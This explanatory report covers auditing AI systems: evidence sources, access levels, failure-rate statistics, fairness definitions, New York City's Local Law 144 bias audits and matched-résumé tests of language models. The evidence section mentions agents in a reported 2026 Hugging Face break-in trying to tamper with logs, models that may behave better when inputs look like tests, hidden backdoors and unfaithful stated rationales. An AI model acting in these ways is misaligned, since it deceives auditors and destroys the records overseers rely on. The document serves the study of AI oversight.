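# Auditing AI Models for Safety and Fairness: Trace Logs, Stated Reasons and Independent Audits

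## What an AI audit is and what an outside auditor can inspect

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured check of the system, or of claims about it, against a stated question or standard. For example, an auditor may check whether a hiring tool advances men and women at similar rates, or whether a company follows its published safety policy. The idea comes from fields such as financial accounting and aviation, where outsiders examine private records and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

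AI auditing is a young practice, and the word "audit" is used loosely. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 papers on audits that cover the whole AI system, not only the model. Nearly two-thirds of those papers proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one. The review compares AI audits with aircraft certification, which requires an independent outside auditor and a traceable procedure tied to a standard. Certification also requires tests at the level of the claim, so a claim about the whole aircraft needs a test of the whole aircraft. Much of what is called AI auditing lacks an independent auditor.

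Auditors vary in how independent they are. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) distinguishes three kinds: internal auditors, who belong to the organisation; external auditors, whom it hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. A strictly independent auditor did not build the system, does not operate it and has no stake in the result. A firm that hopes the same client will hire it again next year has some stake in the result, so it is not fully independent.

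A developer's own testing may use the same methods as an audit, often with better access, but it is not independent. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a company racing to release a model must also judge whether that model is too risky to release, and that commercial deadlines put pressure on its safety staff to sign off early.

Continuous monitoring follows a system in use and picks up changes that might invalidate an earlier audit's conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly distinguishes between auditing before deployment, monitoring during use, and investigating incidents afterwards in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* These activities can overlap. For example, an outside investigation of an incident is also an audit if it checks the evidence against stated questions. Vadlamani,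 Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that auditing itself should continue for as long as a system is in use, because its users and data keep changing.

### Five kinds of evidence

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) works through the example of an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with limited supervision) in a company's purchasing department. The agent matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and flags anything that looks wrong. An outside auditor checking whether it catches fraud has five sources of evidence: its outputs, trace logs, stated rationales and internals, and the documents and staff of the company that runs it.

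Outputs are the easiest evidence to get. For example, the auditor can submit a duplicate invoice with altered payee details and see whether the agent flags it. Cen and Alur regard such evidence as firmly attributable to the system, because the auditor chose the input and the system produced the answer. But the operator sits between the auditor and the system. It could recognise the test and have a better-behaved version answer, or pass off the model's response to some other input as the response to this one. Giving an auditor answers that make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the precedent of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road.

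A trace log is a time-ordered record of what a system received, did and returned. An agent's trace log is also called a transcript. In the purchasing case, it might show that the agent cleared an invoice without opening the delivery receipt, which the output alone would not reveal. Software that the operator controls usually writes the log, and the operator or the hosting company can edit it, delete entries or hand over only part of it. Sometimes the agent can interfere with it too. OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, tried to tamper with logs, as Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

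Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by the strongest adversary it can withstand. An agent's own account can't withstand any. If the provider keeps a log, the agent can't alter it, but the provider can. If the system signs each entry and an outside witness holds a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, rewriting the log later creates a detectable mismatch with the fingerprint. Even then, the provider could have invented the entries before signing them. Preventing this requires hardware that certifies which code produced the record, and it works only if nobody has compromised the hardware.

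A genuine record can also be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that repeatedly took readings of 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because the reading might have been partial. In 74 of those cases, the instrument had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its built-in limit. A signature on such a record would be valid but would cover only the part recorded before the cutoff.

The agent may also give a stated rationale, which is any reason a model gives for a decision, either afterwards or in its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts). The purchasing agent might write that it cleared an invoice because the payee matched the supplier list. The model produces this text, and the developer decides whether outsiders see it. Even an unaltered rationale can mislead, because the model may have cleared the invoice for some other reason. Researchers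 use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a stated rationale reflects what actually produced the decision. An auditor can compare the rationale with the log, for example by checking whether the agent ever opened the supplier list, but a match shows only that the rationale could be true.

A model's internals are its weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while handling a particular input. An auditor might look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the agent meets a suspicious invoice, even when it flags nothing. The developer creates and stores the weights and can refuse to show them. It could also give the auditor a different version from the one its customers use, which is why Ghanem and Al-Bander hold that even full access to internals is not enough unless something shows that the files match the running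 system.

Documents and interviews can give an auditor information that probing the model cannot. Brundage and colleagues list dozens of such sources, including training records, board minutes, approval emails and conversations with staff. In the purchasing department, an email might show that a manager had switched off one of the agent's checks to speed up payments. But the company writes the documents and can leave things out, and its employees may be wary of speaking freely. Brundage and colleagues describe a "completeness problem" at high levels of assurance, where the hard part is confirming that the company has omitted nothing material.

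### Black-box and white-box access

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals. Grey-box access lies in between. For example, the developer might release the chain of thought or the probability of each word but withhold the weights.

In early 2024, most of the outside audits that leading AI companies had volunteered for were black-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such audits could not be rigorous. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses tend to miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. Auditors also cannot separate the model from the filters around it, so a refusal may come from a filter when the model itself would have complied. A developer who knows the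 test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, and can retrain it slightly to see whether it has hidden harmful abilities.

Cen and Alur, by contrast, argued that auditors should get at least black-box access. It protects trade secrets, costs less than the alternatives, and lets the auditor reuse the same test when the developer replaces the model. They grant that it cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Both papers accept that some questions require more than outputs, so they disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later measured the effect of access in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and found that access to internals mattered more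 for detecting manipulation than for estimating a fairness gap.

In practice, more independent auditors usually get less access. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's internal teams may have white-box access, trusted third parties typically get grey-box access, and academic researchers and civil society groups get only black-box access. The people best placed to find a hidden fault are therefore often those with the most reason to play it down. Brundage and colleagues propose graded assurance levels partly so that readers can tell how much an auditor had to take on trust.

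### Average gaps and rare failures

A fairness audit usually estimates a difference between group averages. One common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the gap is six percentage points, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about four points. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin shrinks to a little over one point, because every decision adds information, whether the person was selected or rejected.

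A safety audit often looks for an event that may never appear in the sample, because it is rare or because the system hides it. Safety is also harder to define than fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues note that regulators have quantified some notions of fairness, while much safety research still assumes that people will recognise unsafe behaviour when they see it.

Suppose the auditor has defined failure, runs n independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a system used a million times a day would fail about a thousand times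 a day.

Medical researchers have long used this "rule of three" for side effects that a drug trial did not observe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for these researchers, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers running the trial looked for side effects. Kaur (2026) applied the same arithmetic to AI safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, a widely used public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to reveal common failures. A model that fails on 1 in 100 requests would almost certainly fail at least once on the set, but a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 or higher with the same 95% confidence, an auditor needs roughly 300,000 tests without a failure.

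Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the tests are independent. Test sets often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well. Kaur gives the usual correction for this. If each template has 25 prompts with a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 900 independent ones.

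The bound also holds only for inputs like those the auditor tested. Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers ordinary use, so it does not show how well the test sets represent deliberate attacks. If a model behaves well because its inputs look like a test, the bound applies only to its behaviour on inputs that look like one.

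Running more tests of the same kind is therefore a poor way to find very rare or hidden failures. It is better to use a test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, a skilled attack campaign would draw harmful behaviour from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If one such campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Matching that result would take about 4,400 fixed prompts without a failure, if the dangerous model failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the acceptable one on half as many. But somebody has to establish the 90% figure by running the campaign on a model they know to be dangerous.

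### Conflicting definitions of fairness

Estimating an average is statistically easier, but a fairness auditor must first decide which average to compare. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the same scores were calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race.

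Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict extends beyond COMPAS. If two groups have different base rates (the share of each group that reoffends), a score that predicts imperfectly cannot meet all three of these conditions: it is calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. An example with invented figures for two groups of 100 people shows why.

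| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 80 | 20 |
| Share of the high-risk who reoffend | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Share of the low-risk who reoffend | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The labels mean the same thing in both groups, so the tool passes the test that Northpointe preferred. Yet among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are over six times as likely to be labeled high risk as those in group B. The tool also fails demographic parity, since it labels 80% of one group high risk and 20% of the other.

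Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of the three main definitions of fairness: equal distributions of scores, equal error rates, and scores that mean the same in each group. They also prove that when the groups' data differ, no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because the model will always fail some further criterion. An auditor therefore has to say which definition the audit measured. For instance, a finding of equal selection rates does not show whether the tool wrongly rejects qualified people more often in one group.

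## New York City's hiring law: bias audits built on selection rates

New York City based a law on one of these definitions, a comparison of selection rates. *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools until an independent auditor has calculated how often each tool favours people of each sex and race. When enforcement began in July 2023, the city became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to Wright, Muenster and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). The law requires evidence about outputs, mostly counts of who applied and who advanced. It does not require the auditor to inspect the model or ask why it rejected someone.

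### What the law requires

The law covers software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under *Definitions*, the Rules of the City of New York limit this to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a résumé score the same weight as an interview therefore falls outside the law.

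An employer covered by the law must have a bias audit of the tool that is less than a year old. Before using the tool, it must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and their selection rates. At least ten business days in advance, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

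The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. An auditor cannot have helped to build, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's answers to common questions, confirms that the department keeps no list of approved auditors and that a vendor may commission an audit of its own product. An auditor can therefore satisfy the rule while depending on the audited company for future work.

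Local Law 144 also sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit reveals a large gap between groups can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaching the law. The employer may still breach laws against discrimination, but DCWP does not enforce those and passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. News reports in 2023 wrongly said that companies would have to prove their hiring software was not sexist or racist, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) recall in *Auditing the Audits*.

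### Selection rates and impact ratios

For a tool that decides who advances, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate by dividing the number of people selected by the number who applied. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest selection rate of any group to get the impact ratio. These calculations are done by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by sex combined with race and ethnicity.

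The Rules of the City of New York, under *Bias Audit*, include a worked example of a tool that screens résumés. These are some of its figures:

| Comparison | Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Sex | Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| Race | White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Race | Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
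| Combined | White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Combined | Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

People usually judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule. Under US federal guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The threshold is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it. In the table, only Native American or Alaska Native women have a ratio below 0.8.

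That result comes from 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. Even if every applicant in this group had the same 52.2% chance as a white man, seven or fewer of the 17 would still be selected about a quarter of the time. The rule lets the auditor leave out the ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids false alarms of this kind but also means that the smallest groups often get no ratio. Gerchick and colleagues found that the groups left out for this reason were frequently Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and Native Americans and Alaska Natives.

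The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool advances 95% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is about 0.95, which is close to parity, but the second group's rejection rate is twice the first's. Gerchick and colleagues had a similar problem with two tools that HackerRank, a maker of coding tests, sells to employers, and left both out of their analysis of ratios. One of the tools detects plagiarism, so being "selected" hurts the applicant, and a low ratio for a group would favour that group.

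An impact ratio of 0.7 for women means that, in the recorded data, the tool selected women at 70% of the rate for men. This could be because the software marks down words that appear more often on women's résumés, or because the employer's advertisements attracted fewer women with a licence that the job requires. Distinguishing between these explanations requires a different kind of test, one that changes only the applicant's apparent sex or race.

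The audit also doesn't measure whether a tool selects for skills relevant to the job. A tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large sample, but it would be useless for hiring. The figures cover only one stage of recruitment. DCWP's guidance exempts software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, so such software could keep a group out of the applicant pool without affecting any ratio. A biased interviewer at the next stage would not affect the tool's ratios either. The law also doesn't require any figures on age, disability or pregnancy.

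### Scores above the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose the passing score. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The city illustrates this in its example of how to carry out the audit, which uses a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In the example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.82. When the groups combine sex with race or ethnicity, 25% of Asian women and 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. These groups are very small, with 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men. The law sets no pass mark, so the employer in the example could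 lawfully publish the 0.33 ratio and keep using the tool to score people.

Auditors can use the median score without knowing each employer's cutoff, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. Suppose also that the 20 highest scorers include 16 people from group A and four from group B. An employer that interviews only those 20 has selection rates of 16% and 4%, so its actual impact ratio is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure disparities along the whole range of scores and disclose the cutoffs that employers use.

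### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits done under the law. DCWP keeps no public register, so they searched careers pages, job adverts, privacy policies and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had found 44 audit reports posted by 31 organisations. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one kind of position.

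In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of 386 ratios from 13 reports were above 0.8, because one audit contains many ratios. The city's résumé example has 23. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 60% of such audits would contain at least one that did. This is only a rough check, because ratios within an audit are not independent and the two samples differ, but it suggests that the 53% figure does not mean half of all tools fail badly.

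All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected or scored at less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. They found no clear pattern in the other 59%. Real racial disparities would produce low ratios in these comparisons, but so would chance, since splitting applicants by race creates much smaller groups than splitting them by sex. Readers can seldom tell from the published summaries which it was.

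Some of the arithmetic was also wrong or unorthodox. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, because the denominator is the highest selection rate. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had compared each group with one other than the most selected. In other audits, a group's stated selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table.

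Auditors and vendors nevertheless drew confident conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free of the influence of any bias, although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

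### Test data and pooled data

The rule requires auditors to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. The employer or vendor holds those records and gives them to the auditor. DCWP's guidance sets no minimum period and allows the company to limit the data to certain dates or regions if the audit explains why. Local Law 144 gives the auditor no right of access to anything else. Auditors interviewed for earlier research reported serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed.

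If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. DCWP lets the auditor decide how much is too little and has set no standards for the test data. Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data, and for another 9% Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the kind of data. In the worst cases, the test data had no connection to anything the tool had done. Some audits invented applicants' scores with a random number generator, which favours no group and so will produce ratios near 1 in any large sample, however the tool treats real applicants. Another audit used test data that gave every group the same selection rate.

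Historical data has a different weakness, because the rule lets an auditor pool records from many employers that use the same tool. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, which helps when a small employer may have only a few applicants in some groups, but it can also hide one employer's results. Suppose one company's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. Other companies using the same tool select 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, so the published ratio is 0.95.

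The first company could post that 0.95 on its website as its own audit, as long as it contributed its records to the pool. An employer that had never used the tool could post it without contributing any. The companies in the pool would not have to be hiring for similar jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. They also found "silent duplicates", reports from different employers that repeated the same figures without explanation. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that probably included results from the same analyses.

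### Missing demographic data

Applicants can decline to state their race or sex, and many do. In 83% of the audits, the auditor reported that race or sex information was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing information far outnumbered those without. The rule requires the summary to include the number of applicants with missing information but leaves them out of the calculations. Auditors cannot guess race from names or addresses, because DCWP does not allow inferred demographic data in a bias audit.

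Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could move each ratio. Take a group with n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and suppose that x other applicants have no recorded group. The reported selection rate is s/n. In the most extreme case all x people belong to this group, so its true number of applicants is n + x. If the tool rejected all of them, the number selected stays at s. If it selected all of them, the number rises to s + x. The true selection rate therefore lies between these limits:

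s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Dividing both limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

For example, suppose a tool selected 20 of 50 applicants known to belong to a group, a rate of 0.4, and the most selected group's rate is 0.5. The audit reports a ratio of 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But suppose the tool also assessed 30 applicants whose group is unknown. If all 30 belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate is 20/80, or 0.25, and the ratio is 0.5. If the tool selected them all, the rate is 50/80, or 0.625, and the ratio is 1.25, which would make this group the most selected. The reported ratio of 0.8 is therefore compatible with either a severe disadvantage or a clear advantage for the group.

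When Gerchick and colleagues applied these limits to the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Each ratio has a separate worst case, and these may not all be possible at once, since the same missing applicants cannot all be Black women and also all be Asian men. The researchers describe the limits as demonstrative and accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group.

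They also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants have the same demographic mix as the known ones. If the group in the example made up a third of the known applicants, 10 of the 30 missing applicants would belong to it, and its ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls to 28%.

The proportional assumption is the more plausible of the two, because in a mixed pool of applicants, the people with missing data are far more likely to come from several groups than from one. But an exact match is still doubtful. People who expect discrimination may be more reluctant to state their race, for example, and Gerchick and colleagues also thought an exact match unlikely after reviewing research on how employers collect demographic data. The 28% also includes a worst-case assumption, since it allows for the tool having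 rejected every missing person assigned to the group. It is better read as a count of results that the missing data leaves in doubt than as an estimate of how many tools breach the four-fifths rule.

Modest gaps in the data can create that doubt. The city's own résumé example has 250 people with no recorded sex or race and more than 2,500 whose details are known. If race was missing for all 250, and they had the same racial mix as everyone else, the true ratio for Black applicants, reported as 0.84, could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.94. If all 250 were Black, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27.

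Employers could easily narrow these ranges, because they know whether the tool selected each applicant even when they don't know the applicant's race. In the example with 30 missing applicants, suppose the audit had disclosed that the tool selected 15 of them. The lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.62, because at most 15 of the missing applicants could be rejected members of the group, and the highest would drop from 1.25 to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish selection rates for people who did not disclose their demographic details, which Local Law 144 does not require.

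### Null compliance

These audits come only from employers that published them. In the first months of enforcement, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The evidence does not show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used an automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, perhaps because a recruiter's opinion counted for as much as the score. Two employers could use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how each described its internal process, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that description. An employer might also have sent its notices by email, posted its audit somewhere the students did not find, or commissioned an audit and kept it private because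 it disliked the result.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no evidence that an employer complied but cannot tell whether it broke the law. Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance.

The same discretion probably makes the published results look better than those of the tools in general. An employer that ignored the law for a year would face a theoretical maximum of $547,500 in fines, while publishing a bad audit could expose it to a discrimination case costing much more. Employers with reassuring results therefore have more reason to publish, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why nearly all the ratios they saw were above 0.8.

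The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues had the same problem. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could identify a 2024 successor for 13 of them. The other employers might have let their audits lapse, stopped using the tool or moved the page. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy.

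### The state's audit of enforcement

DCWP has legal powers that students and academics lack, so it could in principle find out which employers are covered. The New York State Comptroller audited how well DCWP had used those powers between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit report, published in December 2025, called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

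DCWP had relied mainly on complaints from the public. The state's auditors tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline with questions about automated hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that on one call, the helpline told the caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and carried out the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including all those with silent duplicates.

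The state's auditors also rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies' published audits. DCWP had identified one problem. The state's auditors identified at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. These violations were unproven, and some companies may have accounted for more than one, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance or better access because both reviews concerned the same companies' published audits. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

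All 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore covers how well DCWP checked employers that had published audits. It does not estimate how many other employers should have published one and did not.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified waiting for complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed, for example, to route and track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and sometimes ask for a demonstration of the tool. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state's auditors had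 identified.

The department's defence is weak on its central point, because a shortage of complaints reveals very little about how many employers comply. Candidates can complain only after learning that an employer used a covered tool, and they are least likely to learn this when the employer fails to give notice. The helpline also misdirected most of the test calls. Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allowed proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it.

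In late August 2026, DCWP's official page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2023 rule and guidance and mentioned no amendment. But the department has had a new commissioner since the start of the year, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In the autumn he set out a strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that DCWP also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before the department contacts them. A better-staffed DCWP could find employers that should have published an audit and make employers correct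 bad audits, but Local Law 144 still would not let it order an employer to drop a tool because of a low impact ratio.

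## Language models that screen résumés: tests with matched applications

New York's impact ratios can show that a tool selects one group less often, but not whether the applicants' race or sex affected its decisions. To test for that effect, an auditor can submit the same application more than once, changing only a demographic cue such as the name, and compare the decisions. This matched-application test requires only black-box access. It suits large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can read a résumé and recommend whether to interview the applicant.

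Social scientists have tested human employers with matched applications for at least fifty years, in studies called correspondence experiments. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest, in which researchers sent out more than 83,000 applications and found that distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers made contact by 2.1 percentage points.

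*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early matched test of a language model, which Anthropic ran on its own Claude 2.0. The model answered 70 kinds of yes-or-no question about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan, while the researchers varied each person's age, race and gender. The model favoured women and non-white people and disfavoured older people. The race effects were smaller when a name implied the person's race than when the prompt stated it.

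### How the test works

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used the 801 real applications for teaching jobs at a large Texas school district that included both a résumé and a video interview. They transcribed the interviews, then removed names, pronouns, colleges and other clues to race or gender. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. Each version got a name strongly associated with its group, matching pronouns, and a college drawn at random from the same three Texas universities so that the college would not favour any group.

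Eight language models rated every version from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases over 90% of the answers matched the intended group. Without this check, a finding of no bias could mean that the model had failed to recognize the applicants' race or gender.

To estimate the effect of a cue, the auditor subtracts one version's score from the other's for each original application and averages the differences. If Dᵢ is the difference for application i, and there are n original applications:

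estimated effect = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / n

standard error = (standard deviation of the Dᵢ) / √n

The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors. Here n is the number of original applications, not queries. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an auditor may query it many times about each version and average the answers. This makes each Dᵢ more precise, but a hundred queries about one teacher's résumé still show only how the model treats that teacher. Gaebler and colleagues therefore clustered their standard errors by original application, treating all versions of one application as related evidence.

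On average, the models rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. In further tests on one model, GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when the prompt was reworded and when the racially diverse Texas district was replaced with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

These gaps support a causal claim because every version has the same work history, so differences in qualifications cannot explain them. Impact ratios for the unaltered applications could not support a causal claim, and they also changed with the minimum rating that counted as a selection. With a minimum of 5, GPT-3.5 selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. With a minimum of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and with a minimum of 3, it selected the groups at nearly equal rates.

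A matched-application test shows the causal effect of only the cue that the auditor changed. If an employer's software deletes names before the model reads the résumé, the model would pass any test that changes only names, but it could still mark down a dialect or an earlier job that is more common in one group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

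### How many applications a test needs

Suppose a tool selects about half of all applicants, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of two percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. If the two groups consist of different people, the number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the selection rate and d is the gap. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.02, n is about 9,800, so the auditor needs roughly 10,000 independent applications per group, or 20,000 in all.

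Pairing reduces this number because most of the variation between applicants cancels out. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares versions of a model on the same test questions, shows that a paired comparison replaces the term 2p(1 − p) with the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ. If changing the name flips the decision in 10% of pairs, the auditor needs about 2,000 pairs, or 4,000 queries. Typically, about 200 of those pairs would flip, 120 in favour of one group and 80 in favour of the other. If 20% of pairs flip, the auditor needs about 4,000 pairs.

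*Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness audits of medical AI agents, warns that a count of flips cannot distinguish a consistent preference for one group from flips that favour each group equally often. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no decisions, compares the number of flips in each direction. It can still miss effects that cancel out, for example if a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs.

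Some recent audits are large enough to detect very small gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of Black and white résumés per model. If a model decided differently on the two résumés in 10% of pairs, a sample of that size could detect a gap of about 0.6 percentage points.

### Four studies from 2026

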